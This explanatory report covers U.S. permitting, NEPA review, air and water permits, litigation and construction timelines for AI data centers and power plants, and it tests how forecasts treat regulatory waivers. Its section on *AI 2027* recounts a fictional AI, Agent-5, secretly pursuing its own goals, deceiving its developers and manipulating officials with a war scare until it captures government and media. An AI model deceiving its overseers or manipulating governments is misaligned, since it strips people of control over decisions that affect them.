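# Permitting, environmental review and special economic zones in a rapid AI-driven buildout

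## How a large industrial site is approved and built

Permitting is the process by which governments decide whether, where and on what conditions someone may build and run a facility. In the United States, cities, counties, states and the federal government all take part, and a data center, chip factory or power plant usually needs approvals from several of them. A permit is an official approval that the law requires for a stage of construction or operation. An environmental review is a study of a project's likely effects that an agency must complete before it decides. It informs the decision but is not itself a permit.

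AI developers want very large data centers, often with power plants beside them, and since 2025 the federal government has tried to approve both faster. Some forecasts of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, involve much faster construction, with factories, data centers and power plants built within months in the late 2020s. They assume that governments grant waivers, which are decisions that a legal requirement will not apply to a project or place. How much a waiver helps depends on which legal step it removes, how much that step was delaying the project, and who can still stop the project afterwards.

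An imaginary site shows the ordinary sequence: a campus of several data center buildings on private farmland, with its own gas power plant.

### Zoning and building permits

The developer buys the land, or an option on it. The next step depends on the county's zoning, the local law that sets which uses are allowed on each parcel. If the zone allows data centers "by right", county staff check the plans against the code and no elected body votes on the project. Otherwise the developer needs the elected board to approve a rezoning or a special permission, usually after a public hearing. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centers, has ended by-right approval on most of its large available parcels, as Virginia Business reported.

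Building permits follow. A legal overview on Mondaq lists them alongside grading, noise and traffic approvals, all of which are local. Most of these are technical checks that a competent builder can expect to pass, but rezoning is a political choice, and the board may refuse it.

The federal government has little authority at this stage. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025), an individual data center has a compact footprint and typically falls under state and local control. The Federal Power Act also leaves the siting of most power plants to the states, including plants on the data center's own land. Exceptions include nuclear reactors, which need a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and privately owned hydroelectric dams, which need one from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC).

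### Air, water and wildlife

The gas plant needs an air permit under New Source Review, a Clean Air Act program that requires approval before anyone builds a large source of pollution. Where the local air meets national standards, the builder must show that the plant will not significantly worsen air quality. Where the air fails a standard, the rules are stricter, and the builder must offset the plant's emissions with cuts elsewhere. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets the minimum requirements, but state and local air agencies issue most air permits for data centers, according to EPA's *Clean Air Act Resources for Data Centers*.

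The permitting burden depends heavily on size, which regulators measure by a plant's potential to emit, and this can be far above what it actually emits. Gibson Dunn's *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource for Data Centers*, a law firm's note, describes a common way to avoid the major permit. The developer accepts a federally enforceable cap that keeps potential emissions under the threshold, which makes the plant a "synthetic minor source". Minor permits come faster, and data centers and their power suppliers often rely on them, as S&P Global reported. Until recently, most data centers had little to permit besides backup generators. In November 2025, Virginia had over 660 data centers and 184 New Source Review permits associated with them, the Congressional Research Service found, and the vast majority of the permits covered diesel engines for backup power. A campus that burns gas around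 the clock is a much larger undertaking to permit under the same law.

The builder may not start work on the plant until the air permit arrives. In May 2026, the EPA proposed letting builders start earlier on concrete pads and other parts that emit nothing, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Seeks to Loosen Air Permitting to Speed Up Data Centers*. Once it is running, a large plant also needs an operating permit under Title V of the Clean Air Act. This permit combines the plant's obligations in one enforceable document and normally lasts no more than five years.

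Water permits involve a federal agency more often. A developer that wants to fill a federally protected wetland or stream needs a permit under Section 404 of the Clean Water Act, and in most states the Army Corps of Engineers issues it. Section 401 also requires a certification, usually from the state, that the discharge will meet water-quality rules, so a state can block the federal permit by refusing to certify. The Corps covers most pipeline and power-line crossings with standing "nationwide permits" for routine work and requires individual permits for projects that may do significant damage. A separate permit, usually issued by the state, covers pollutants released into rivers and lakes, including warm cooling water and muddy construction runoff.

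Section 7 of the Endangered Species Act requires a federal agency to consult the government's wildlife services before it approves anything that may affect a listed species or its critical habitat. If a project needs a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers, the Corps must do this. If the project involves no federal decision, Section 7 requires no consultation, but the act still bans the builder from killing endangered animals.

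### Power, equipment and construction

A power plant that will feed the transmission grid needs an interconnection study, in which the grid operator works out whether the plant would endanger reliability and what new equipment the grid would need. FERC's rules require the study, which is usually done before construction starts and alongside other work on the project. For a plant on the customer's own site, the local utility does the study under state or local rules. Large new consumers of power may also need a study, but no national standard governs those studies.

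The grid study is partly a legal step and partly an engineering one. Regulators require it, and they could require it sooner. But if it shows that the grid needs a new substation, someone has to build one, and a waiver can't shorten the construction time.

A gas pipeline inside one state generally needs only that state's approval, while an interstate pipeline needs a federal certificate from FERC. The gas supply for the planned 4.5-gigawatt plant at Homer City, Pennsylvania, which is to power a data center, falls under federal jurisdiction because it would come through an interstate transmission pipeline.

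Gas turbines are now the slowest item to arrive. Bobby Noble, who manages gas turbine research at the Electric Power Research Institute, wrote in March 2026 that large ones take more than five years from order to delivery. Smaller ones take 18 to 36 months, according to The Vanguard USA's *Oak Ridge report puts gas turbine waits past five years*, which also cites an estimate by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie that the average wait in 2021 was about two years. In Reuters' *AI power rush sends data centres hunting for used turbines*, a Wood Mackenzie analyst puts the current American average at six years. Martucci (2026), in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*, reported that GE Vernova was already taking reservations for 2031. The estimates vary with turbine size and the date they were made, but all the recent ones for large turbines far exceed the roughly 12 to 18 months that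 one data center building usually takes to construct, according to JLARC, the Virginia legislature's audit commission.

### When federal environmental review applies

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since 1970, requires federal agencies to conduct environmental reviews of major federal actions. Because this duty falls on agencies rather than builders, much private construction is not covered. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, a "major federal action" does not include private projects with little or no federal money, or those where federal involvement is too slight for any agency to control the outcome. In practice, a private site comes under NEPA when it uses federal land, receives substantial federal funding or needs a permit from a federal agency.

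The imaginary campus needs no NEPA review because its land and money are private and the state issues its air permit. But if its access road crossed a wetland and required an individual permit from the Corps, NEPA would apply to that permit decision. If the campus stood on a federal reservation, NEPA would apply to the lease itself. Some states have similar laws, such as the California Environmental Quality Act, so a project with no federal connection can still face a state review.

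Once NEPA applies, the agency has to choose a level of review. The lightest is the categorical exclusion, which comes first in *The NEPA Process* (2026), a flowchart from the White House Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ). It covers a class of federal actions that normally has no significant effect and so needs no full NEPA study. The SBA Office of Advocacy (2026), which represents small businesses within the federal government, gives road repair, trail maintenance and equipment upgrades as examples. The agency typically checks only that nothing unusual about the site makes the exclusion inappropriate. *NEPA by the Numbers* (Manitius, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) puts the time at days or weeks.

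If no categorical exclusion applies, and the agency expects no significant effects or cannot tell whether there will be any, it writes an environmental assessment. The Congressional Research Service's *National Environmental Policy Act* (2025) gives the statutory limits as one year and 75 pages, not counting appendices. The agency then either issues a "finding of no significant impact", which ends the review, or concludes that the project needs a full environmental impact statement.

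The environmental impact statement is the longest form of NEPA review, and the law requires one when an agency expects significant environmental effects. The agency must describe the foreseeable effects, compare a reasonable range of alternatives and invite public comment. The law allows two years and 150 to 300 pages, but the lead agency may extend the deadlines, so a review can take longer. Categorical exclusions cover the vast majority of federal actions, and only a small share need an impact statement.

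NEPA requires an agency to study a project's environmental effects, but it does not dictate what the agency then decides. The Supreme Court has said that NEPA "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". Under NEPA, an agency may approve a project even after finding that it will do serious harm. Exempting a project from NEPA therefore removes the study and the lawsuits over it, but the project still needs all the same permits.

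### Who can sue

Opponents of a project bring a NEPA lawsuit against the agency, usually under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenging federal decisions. They argue that the agency chose too light a level of review or ignored an important effect, and the court decides whether the agency acted arbitrarily. In 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer to agencies on these choices and to look only at the effects of the project at hand. Since 2023, developers have also been able to sue an agency for finishing its review late.

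Arnold & Porter's *Fast-Tracked but Not Frictionless* (2026), a law firm's survey of data center litigation, finds that challenges are most numerous at the local level, over zoning, rather than in federal review. Opponents typically claim that the county gave faulty public notice or that the approval contradicts the county's land-use plan. Such claims can succeed on procedure alone. A Virginia court struck down three data center rezonings because the county had advertised ordinances that the public could not yet inspect. Opponents can also sue under state environmental review laws. In June 2026, the Minnesota Court of Appeals sent back a city's decision to proceed without an environmental impact statement.

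A site can face two other kinds of lawsuit after construction has begun. The Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act let private citizens sue a polluter, for instance for running turbines without a permit. Under the Clean Air Act, they must first notify the federal government, and they cannot sue if the government is already diligently prosecuting the violation. Neighbors can also bring a nuisance claim under common law, arguing that noise or vibration unreasonably interferes with the use of their property. They don't have to show a defect in any permit, so waiving the permits would not by itself prevent such a claim.

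Arnold & Porter notes that much of this litigation is still pending, so its survey is better evidence of who can sue than of how often plaintiffs win.

### Legal delay and the critical path

Many steps in a project run at the same time, so adding up the months each approval takes would overstate how much the approvals delay it. Builders plan around the critical path, the longest chain of dependent steps, which sets the completion date. Legal delay is how much sooner the project would finish if an approval were instant and everything else stayed the same, so a permit off the critical path causes no legal delay, even if it takes months.

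In an illustrative case, the permit for a data center building takes 6 months and construction takes another 18, so the building is ready in month 24. The permit for its power plant takes 12 months. The developer orders the turbines on the first day, but they take 30 months to arrive, long after the permit is granted. Installing them takes another 6 months, so the site opens in month 36. If the government waived every permit, the building would be ready in month 18 but would have no power until month 36, so the site would open no earlier.

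If the turbines instead arrive in 6 months, the power plant still has to wait for its permit until month 12 and is ready in month 18. The building still takes until month 24, so it sets the opening date. With all permits waived, the building is ready in month 18 and the power plant in month 12, so the site opens 6 months earlier. The whole gain comes from waiving the building permit, even though the power plant's permit takes twice as long.

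| Illustrative case | Opens with permits | Opens with all permits waived | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turbines take 30 months | Month 36 | Month 36 | None |
| Turbines take 6 months | Month 24 | Month 18 | 6 months |
| As in the first row, but every physical step is ten times faster | Month 12.6 | Month 3.6 | 9 months |

The last row is closest to a forecast in which sites are built within months. Permits that add no delay at today's pace take up most of the schedule once the physical work shrinks to a few weeks or months, so a waiver becomes more valuable as the physical steps get faster. This may not hold if only one step speeds up. Suppose turbines take 12 months to arrive and the waiver saves 6 months. If builders then cut construction from 18 months to 12, the waiver no longer saves any time, because delivering and installing the turbines takes 18 months with or without permits.

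The result also depends on whether the developer is willing to order turbines before receiving the air permit, at the risk of not getting it. If lenders refuse to finance an early order, the 30-month wait for turbines starts only in month 12, the site opens in month 48, and a waiver saves a full year. The turbine wait and the agency's permitting time are the same whether the developer orders early or late.

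## What the scenarios assume about regulation

A waiver saves the most time when the physical work takes months rather than years, and several forecasts of superintelligence describe work that fast in the late 2020s. These forecasts contain some detailed estimates of how fast machines could build more machines, but much less about who would approve the factories.

### The zones in *AI 2027*

In the best-known of these forecasts, *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tell the story of a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, racing to build ever more capable AI. They present it as one possible future among many. When they published it in April 2025, they considered 2027 the most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, though their median dates were somewhat later. The story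 has two endings, and both include special economic zones, which are bounded areas where different tax, customs, administrative or legal rules apply.

In the "race" ending, OpenBrain ignores signs that its AI is deceiving it. By mid-2028 a successor called Agent-5 is far more intelligent than any person and secretly works toward its own ends. The United States and China each create a network of zones for new factories and laboratories, where "AI acts as central planner and red tape is waived". Investors put trillions of dollars into the zones, and people who have lost their jobs to AI move there for high pay. Agent-5 directs every detail of their construction work through phones and augmented-reality glasses. Most of the new capacity is used to build more capacity, and by the end of the year the factories produce a million robots a month. The zone economy would double about once a year on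 its own, and trade with the ordinary economy makes it grow faster.

The world economy now doubles roughly every twenty years. The one-year doubling time in *AI 2027* rests largely on an analogy with car factories, which produce about their own weight in cars in less than a year. A robot economy run by superintelligent AI might therefore reproduce itself in under a year, if raw materials last. The estimate includes no time for approvals because the waiver has already removed them.

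In this ending, an arms race and the government's reliance on Agent-5's advice make the waiver possible. Agent-5 convinces the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, and Chinese AI systems make the same argument in Beijing about the United States. Senior officials have been consulting Agent-5 since late 2027, and by mid-2028 the authorities almost always follow its recommendations.

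AI 2027 deliberately avoids giving Agent-5 magical powers of persuasion. Agent-5 lobbies and trades favors as people do, and AI 2027 states that its story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. That is hard to accept for the zones in particular, because companies already employ typical lobbyists to ask for faster permits, and large American sites still need those permits. The waiver seems to require either the war scare or an adviser much better than a lobbyist.

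Later expansions need less persuasion. In 2029, governments create more zones around the world, which is "not a hard sell" because the early investors have become trillionaires. In 2030, the AI gets permission to build in areas people had kept for themselves, and by then it has captured government and media.

Some regulation remains in AI 2027. New medicines arrive weekly, but the US Food and Drug Administration still has to approve them, at a speed the scenario calls "unprecedented (but still excruciatingly slow)". AI 2027 doesn't explain why a government that defers to Agent-5 about factories would keep a slow drug regulator. Drug trials take time partly because doctors have to wait to see how a medicine affects patients, so some of the delay may not come from regulation. It may also be easier to suspend rules inside a special economic zone than across a whole country.

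### The slowdown ending

In the other ending, OpenBrain's oversight committee votes to slow down. Researchers catch the deceptive AI, shut it off and build a safer one that follows its instructions. The United States and China still announce special economic zones in February 2028, to build up a robot economy "without the usual red tape", and the zones are running by May. In *AI 2027*, rivalry with China and an AI whose advice the president trusts are therefore enough to produce the waiver, even without a deceptive AI.

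AI faces stronger political opposition in this version. It is an election year, OpenBrain is unpopular, and most voters want AI development to stop. Populists in both parties demand stricter controls, and the vice president campaigns on having prevented dangerous superintelligence. Yet nobody in the story directs this anger at the zones. Neither ending includes a lawsuit over a zone or a county that refuses to host one, and neither names the law that authorizes the zones.

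Once approvals are out of the way, Kokotajlo and colleagues expect the remaining bottleneck to be physical, because companies still have to buy, move and assemble equipment. The United States builds about a million cars a month, so they estimate that converting a tenth of its car plants might yield 100,000 robots a month. In their scenario, robot output is on course to reach a million a month by the middle of the year. They concede that no past conversion of assembly lines has been this fast, but find it plausible because AI would direct every worker and track every supplier at once. They also cite a claim by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that Elon Musk built a huge data center in about 10 percent of the usual time. They take that claim "with a massive grain of salt", and say they would otherwise have projected much faster growth.

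Converting car plants to make the first robots would also require fewer approvals than building new factories on farmland with the same output. The car plants already stand on industrial land and hold operating permits, although major equipment changes could require new ones. The waiver matters more once the builders run out of plants to convert.

### How other forecasts treat regulation

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI, gives the fullest estimate of how fast a robot economy could grow. Forethought calls it a rough research note, and Kokotajlo and colleagues largely endorse it on this question. Forethought expects AI to direct human workers first, which might raise physical output about tenfold. Robots that build robots would come next, followed eventually by very small machines that reproduce in days or weeks.

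Forethought estimates the first doubling time for robots in two ways:

- **Factories.** American manufacturers in 2022 had about twice as much physical capital as the value they produced that year, so factories devoted to making more factories might double in about two years. Better management by AI could cut this to a year or less.
- **Robots.** A humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year would pay for itself in about five months. But doubling the number of robots that fast would mean building new factories in weeks, so Forethought lengthens the estimate to one or two years. It then shortens it again to about a year, because AI would replace much of the paid human thinking that goes into making a robot.

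The note's main text puts the first doubling at around a year, but its appendix concludes with "a few years".

Regulation appears in the note only as a caveat. Forethought writes that the spread of AI-directed labor will depend on "human adaptability, regulation and other human factors", but the estimate does not account for these factors. Forethought treats the time needed to build a factory, currently one to two years, as a small correction because builders in a hurry have finished very ambitious factories in less than a year. A one-year approval process would take as long as the doubling time.

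Two of the group's researchers, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill, address the politics more directly in the Forethought podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?* They discuss why authoritarian governments might have a structural advantage in this kind of growth, and whether such a country could lose the race to AGI but still win the industrial one. If so, faster approvals could be part of the reason, and the forecasts would need a separate estimate for each country.

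In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected the largest AI training cluster to need about 100 gigawatts of power by around 2030, more than a fifth of American electricity production. He argued that the country could supply it, mostly from natural gas, and blamed slow permitting and corporate climate pledges for much of the difficulty. His proposals included exempting projects from NEPA, overriding utility regulation through federal action, and using federal powers to open up land. These specifics make his account easier to check than a general reference to red tape. But he assumed that concern about national security would create the political will, and said little about what states or courts might do.

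There is also a general economic argument that governments will loosen their rules. If AI could multiply a country's output many times over and give it military superiority, any country that kept strict rules would fall behind one that didn't. People have evaded restrictions on valuable technology before. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machines, to keep its industrial machinery to itself. Smugglers still took out workers, machines and blueprints, and Parliament eventually repealed the bans.

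This is reasonable evidence that regulation won't hold back a very profitable technology everywhere for several decades, but much weaker evidence about whether it could delay one site by a year. A developer can't hide a power plant from a county board, but can build it in another county or country. Someone could accept the whole economic argument and still expect most large American factories to wait for their permits.

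### Zones that restrict growth

*AI 2040*, released in July 2026 by AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, is a scenario in which zones serve the opposite purpose. In its "Plan A", which the group presents as a recommendation rather than a prediction, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group puts the chance of this plan, or something like it, at 5 to 20 percent.

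*Introducing Plan A* (Scott Alexander, 2026) describes a plan in which the two countries and their partners confine AI-assisted industrial growth to special economic zones that all of them monitor. They want to stop one country from outgrowing and then crushing the other, and to catch anyone who uses the new technology to make weapons. The zones also keep enormous factories away from people's homes. Governments cap the yearly growth of robot and computer production at fourfold, and companies must buy a permit for each robot, at around $200,000. By design, permits become the main limit on growth.

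Even so, the economy grows by double or triple digits each year, which leaves little room for slow approvals inside the zones. Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and contributed some writing to the new scenario, acknowledges that the political will comes from a stipulation that America makes only good decisions, while other countries behave as they realistically would. The scenario also expresses the hope that trustworthy AI forecasters will show voters and politicians which policies work. This mechanism is more attractive than Agent-5's lobbying, but it also assumes that good enough advice can overcome political resistance.

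### The case for slower change

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject this picture in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing an AI method, turning it into useful products, and getting people and organizations to adopt them. They expect adoption to take decades, because institutions have to change their habits and rules, and because safety concerns rightly slow it where mistakes have serious consequences. One of their examples is the electrification of factories. Owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they also rearranged their buildings and the way people worked, which took about forty years.

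On this view, design was never the slowest step in building a factory. Even if an AI designs a better one in an afternoon, people still have to finance it, approve it, connect it to the grid and learn to run it. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to keep control of high-stakes decisions, so they would not accept the assumption that officials simply follow an AI's advice.

Their historical cases may be a poor guide to the zones, however. The factory owners who adopted electricity each decided for themselves and faced no emergency. In *AI 2027*, two governments each make a single decision because they fear losing a war. *AI 2027* compares the result with the Second World War, when car factories switched to making planes and tanks. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether leaders would see AI as a wartime emergency.

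The disagreement is also about how capable AI will become, and how soon. In a joint article later in 2025, the two teams agreed that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it in the near future. They still disagreed about whether to expect strong AGI that soon. Carnegie Endowment (2026), reviewing forecasts of AI's effect on jobs, similarly lists the speed of AI progress and the pace of its spread through the economy among the reasons experts disagree.

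### Four assumptions behind a waiver

A waiver on the scale of the one in *AI 2027* requires that leaders want it, the law permits it, agencies can carry it out, and nobody else can block it. Most of the argument in the scenarios is for the first condition. The distinction matters because each failure has different consequences. If leaders don't want a waiver, nothing changes. If an agency is slow, the waiver arrives late, and if a court intervenes, a company may be left with a half-built factory.

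**Leaders want it.** This is the easiest assumption to believe, since some leaders already do. In August 2026, South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, called for deregulation and for officials to handle administrative steps in parallel so that AI-related projects could start sooner, according to The Korea Times' *Lee urges earliest possible implementation of AI-related investment projects* (2026). Samsung Electronics and SK hynix have pledged 800 trillion won for the chip cluster alone. But even with Lee's support, some steps will take time. His government still plans to pass a special law to create the zones, and he has given officials until 2028 to move the functions of a military airport in support of the chip cluster.

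**The scenarios assume that the law allows the waivers they describe.** An American president can waive a legal requirement only if a law gives the executive that power. Otherwise, Congress would have to grant it. State or local governments handle zoning and most air permits, so a federal zone would also need either the state's cooperation or preemption, in which federal law overrides state or local law. "Red tape is waived" could refer to any of these requirements, or to labor and safety rules as well.

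AI 2027 does address the law at another point in the slowdown ending. The president uses the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the government powers over private industry, to shut down the AGI projects of five trailing companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. A footnote explains that this is legally and politically possible because the companies' leaders cooperate, accepting token payments and not suing in return for a place in the merged project. The government can make such a bargain with five companies, but a zone would affect far more people, including neighbors, landowners and local officials, and the scenario doesn't explain why none of them would go to court.

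**Agencies can carry out the waivers.** Officials who waive permits still have to draw the zone's boundary, decide which rules continue to apply inside it, and lease any public land. AI could help a great deal with this work. In the slowdown ending, superintelligent AI helps the FDA approve cures at unprecedented speed. Permitting agencies could similarly use AI to check an application in hours without taking away anyone's right to object, but AI could not shorten a public comment period set by law.

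**Nobody else can block the buildout.** The scenarios discuss this assumption least. In the race ending, the AI eventually controls the institutions that might resist, and in the slowdown ending the question of resistance doesn't come up. In reality, opponents can still go to court after officials approve a project, as they did over the three Virginia rezonings. Campaigners have also begun to organize against special economic zones. AI Now Institute's *Oppose State "Special Economic Zones"* argues that the zones aren't accountable to the community and that their benefits rarely reach residents.

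These assumptions are linked. A serious war scare would give leaders a stronger motive, and it might also make Congress quicker to pass a law and judges more reluctant to stop a project. That is the best argument for the scenarios' focus on motive. But the waiver then depends on the emergency, so a forecast of rapid construction in peacetime can't assume it.

### What a delay does to growth

A simple model shows how much the waiver is worth to a growing robot economy. It is an illustration and not a forecast. Suppose that factories, robots and power plants together form a stock of capital, K, that produces more of itself at rate *a*. If each new addition must wait for a time L before it can start work, then today's growth depends on how much capital existed L years ago:

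dK/dt = a · K(t − L)

If the stock grows steadily at rate *r*, it was smaller by a factor of exp(−rL) when the current additions began. This gives

r = a · exp(−rL)

With no lag, *r* equals *a*. A doubling time of one year corresponds to a rate of about 0.69 per year. A one-year lag reduces the rate to 0.44 and lengthens the doubling time to about 1.56 years. A two-year lag reduces the rate to 0.35 and lengthens the doubling time to 2 years. Over five years of steady growth, the economy grows 32-fold with no lag, about 9-fold with a one-year lag, and less than 6-fold with a two-year lag.

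The same lag does more damage to a faster economy:

| Doubling time with no lag | With a 1-year lag | With a 2-year lag |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 18.7 months | 24 months |
| 6 months | 12 months | 16.5 months |
| 1 month | 5.1 months | 8 months |

If every new plant had to wait a year for approval, an economy that could otherwise double every month would take about five months to double. Forethought expects technology to shorten the doubling time as production expands, so a fixed approval period would slow growth moderately in the first year and much more a few years later.

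In the model, a delay slows growth by the same amount whatever its cause, so a year spent waiting for turbines counts as much as a year spent waiting for a permit. An estimate of a waiver's value should include only the legal delay in L. Builders could shorten that delay by applying for permits long before they have the equipment to use them.

The formula also describes growth already under way, whereas at the start a lag postpones everything. If a government created a zone in mid-2028 and each new factory then needed a year of approvals before construction, no new factory could open before mid-2029. The million robots a month that *AI 2027* has by the end of 2028 would all have to come from plants that already existed.

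## Evidence across many projects on the causes of delay

A waiver can shorten only the legal part of the wait before a new site opens, and no dataset measures that part directly. Federal agencies record how long their reviews take, and market analysts record how late data centers open, but neither estimates when the same project would have opened with instant approvals. Researchers therefore have to infer the legal delay.

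### How long NEPA reviews take

The latest government-wide figures are in the Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025), which covers 1,903 environmental impact statements. The median time from an agency's public notice that it was starting a statement to the final document fell from 3.6 years for statements finished in 2019 to 2.2 years for those finished in 2024. But agencies finished only 41 percent of the 2024 statements within the two-year limit Congress set in 2023. Of all 1,903 statements, 118 took a year or less, and 15 took between 13 and 14 years.

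Most federal decisions don't receive this level of review. Zapatka and Landau's *NEPA by the Numbers* covers about 32,000 energy-related reviews, mostly from 2000 to 2025. Agencies used a categorical exclusion for 91 percent of them.

| Level of review | How common | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Categorical exclusion | 91% of energy-related reviews | Days or weeks |
| Environmental assessment | Part of the remaining 9% | 9.6 months on average at the Department of Transportation |
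| Environmental impact statement | About 1% of all federal reviews | Median of 2.2 years in 2024 |

The figure for environmental assessments is probably too low. It covers only those that the Department of Transportation started and finished between 2021 and 2023, so it could not include one that took four years. An analysis of 19 solar projects that had environmental assessments, published in Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, found that 13 took more than a year.

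The share of reviews that avoid an impact statement is also a poor guide to how the largest projects are reviewed. Zapatka and Landau caution that a few major projects can matter more than many small ones, and they found that agencies tend to give larger solar plants heavier reviews. A gigawatt-scale campus on federal land is much more likely to need an impact statement than the average federal action.

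Even when a project needs an environmental impact statement, the length of the review doesn't measure how much the review delayed the project. The Council on Environmental Quality included pauses in its figures, so if a developer stopped a review for a year to redesign the project, that year counts. Agencies also took a median of 2.8 months to issue a decision after the final environmental impact statement, although the Council's rules generally required them to wait only 30 days. The Council takes this as a sign that something other than its rules was delaying the decisions.

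The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, argues that environmental reviews are rarely the main cause of delay. It cites a 2011 Congressional Research Service report that found little data showing that NEPA played a significant part in delays. This is weaker support than data showing that reviews cause little delay.

### Lawsuits over NEPA reviews

Over one thirteen-year period before 2020, opponents sued over about one in 450 NEPA decisions. That rate is low partly because nobody contests most routine exclusions, and it is far higher for large energy projects. *Resources* found that lawsuits had challenged a third of the solar projects and half of the wind projects that completed an impact statement, nearly always after the agency had made its decision.

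Agencies usually win these cases. The Breakthrough Institute's *The Procedural Hangover* covers more than 1,400 of them, and judges found a legal flaw and ordered the agency to revise its work in only 26 percent of the rulings. The median project spent one year and seven months in court, and 7 percent spent more than six years. *Another Attempt to Measure NEPA's Impact*, a 2025 post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, argues that the Institute left many of the methodological problems in its earlier work unsolved, and that it acknowledges some of these limits but ignores them in its policy recommendations.

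The Breakthrough Institute's *Understanding NEPA Litigation*, an earlier study of appeals from 2013 to 2022, gives a much longer average of 4.2 years from the published review to the end of the appeal. The study includes only appealed cases and measures from the review rather than from the lawsuit. The cases most often concerned the management of public land, particularly forests, so the study is weak evidence about factories and data centers.

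Plaintiffs have done worse since the Supreme Court told judges in May 2025 to defer to agencies. The law firm Carlton Fields counted 17 lower-court rulings on NEPA claims by early August of that year, and plaintiffs won three of them. NAEP, an association of environmental professionals, counted 13 appellate decisions after the Supreme Court's ruling and found that agencies won 92 percent of them. Both samples are small.

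A lawsuit doesn't stop construction by itself. Unless a judge suspends the approval, the developer may keep building at the risk of losing later. The time a case spends in court is therefore an upper limit on the delay it causes. The actual delay depends on whether the judge suspends the approval and whether the developer and lenders are willing to proceed before the ruling.

### Data centers that avoid federal water permits

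For a data center on private land, the federal decision most likely to trigger NEPA review is an Army Corps of Engineers permit to fill a wetland or stream. In 2023 the Supreme Court made that permit much less common by ruling in *Sackett v. EPA* that the Clean Water Act protects far fewer streams and wetlands than regulators had assumed.

*The 'time-consuming' permits dozens of data centers are skipping* (Willson 2026), an E&E News investigation, describes how data centers have used the change. POLITICO, which owns E&E News, analyzed 95 Army Corps documents and permit records from January 2024 to June 2026 and found at least 26 data centers being built in sensitive streams and wetlands with streamlined permits. The Corps can issue these permits without asking the public about the site. Dozens more data centers, in states such as Texas, Utah and West Virginia, had no wetlands permit.

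One of the sites without a permit belongs to Stargate, the data center venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. Its developers had applied for a permit covering more than 600 acres in Milam County, Texas. They withdrew the application after the EPA told its regulators in 2025 to read the Supreme Court's ruling even more narrowly, which led the developers to conclude that the federal government no longer regulated the site's wetlands. Near Canton, Ohio, an Amazon-backed project needed a permit and received a streamlined one in August 2025. A neighbor who later signed a petition against the project learned of it only the following winter, when construction equipment was already on the site.

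These counts are minimums, because a search of Corps records finds only developers who contacted the Corps, and industry experts told Willson that some in dry states may never do so. POLITICO also didn't estimate what share of all data centers avoid the permit. Federal News Network's *Army Corps reviews Google data center proposal, seeks public input* (2026) cites nearly 3,000 new American data centers in development or under construction, so 26 is a small number by comparison. It also mentions a Google project in Virginia on which the Corps invited public comment, so some sites still go through the fuller process.

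Nobody has measured the time saved. Wayne D'Angelo, a lawyer for energy and manufacturing companies, told Willson that even working out which waters needed a permit used to "take an incredibly long time". A guest on PBS said a streamlined permit for data centers could shorten a project by a couple of years. Both were describing only the permit, so the legal delay may be smaller.

Local boards can still refuse to rezone the land, and some states protect wetlands under their own laws. But opponents lose a federal comment period, and often a federal decision they could challenge in court. Willson (2026) reports in *Army Corps to offer streamlined water permits for data centers* that the Corps has since renewed its streamlined nationwide permits for five years and made data centers explicitly eligible. By May, AI and mining lobbyists were asking for still wider use of the permits, according to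 Willson (2026) in *Energy, AI groups call for expanding streamlined water permits*.

### How long construction takes

Several groups now use satellite images, permits and company announcements to measure how long data centers take to build. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, follows the largest American AI campuses from land clearing to first operation, and then to one gigawatt of power. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) covers 138 American projects that were due to open in 2025, with 82 percent of the capacity added that year. Sightline Climate, a research firm, tracks 777 projects larger than 50 megawatts, and Goldman Sachs uses schedules from the data company Aterio.

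| Who gives the figure | When the clock starts | Construction time |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Land clearing or first visible work | Just over 1 year to about 3.6 years |
| SynMax | Land clearing | Median of about 18 months |
| Goldman Sachs | Once permits are secured | 18 to 24 months |
| Sightline Climate | Not specified | 12 to 18 months |

GlobeSt (2026) reported Epoch's range, and Business Report's *The US data center boom isn't dying* (2026) gave SynMax's median. The figures agree fairly well, considering that Epoch's sites are the largest. But Epoch's dates are partly estimates. When Epoch cannot see whether a building is running, it assumes operation starts 150 days after the roof is finished, or later if the cooling or power equipment is missing.

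SynMax found that the median build in 2025 was five months shorter than its earlier baseline, and that very large campuses went up as fast as smaller ones. Developers used standard designs and prefabricated parts. The fastest project was one of Meta's, where the first structures appeared eight weeks after land clearing began. Meta put computer chips in industrial tents there while the permanent buildings were unfinished. SynMax reports that location has largely stopped affecting construction speed, which suggests that local rules make little difference once work is under way.

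None of this measures how long developers waited before they cleared the land, so a two-year rezoning fight before then would not be counted. The full process, from land purchase to delivery, can take more than four years, according to *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, an article by the research firm SemiAnalysis (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros, 2026).

### Why projects run late

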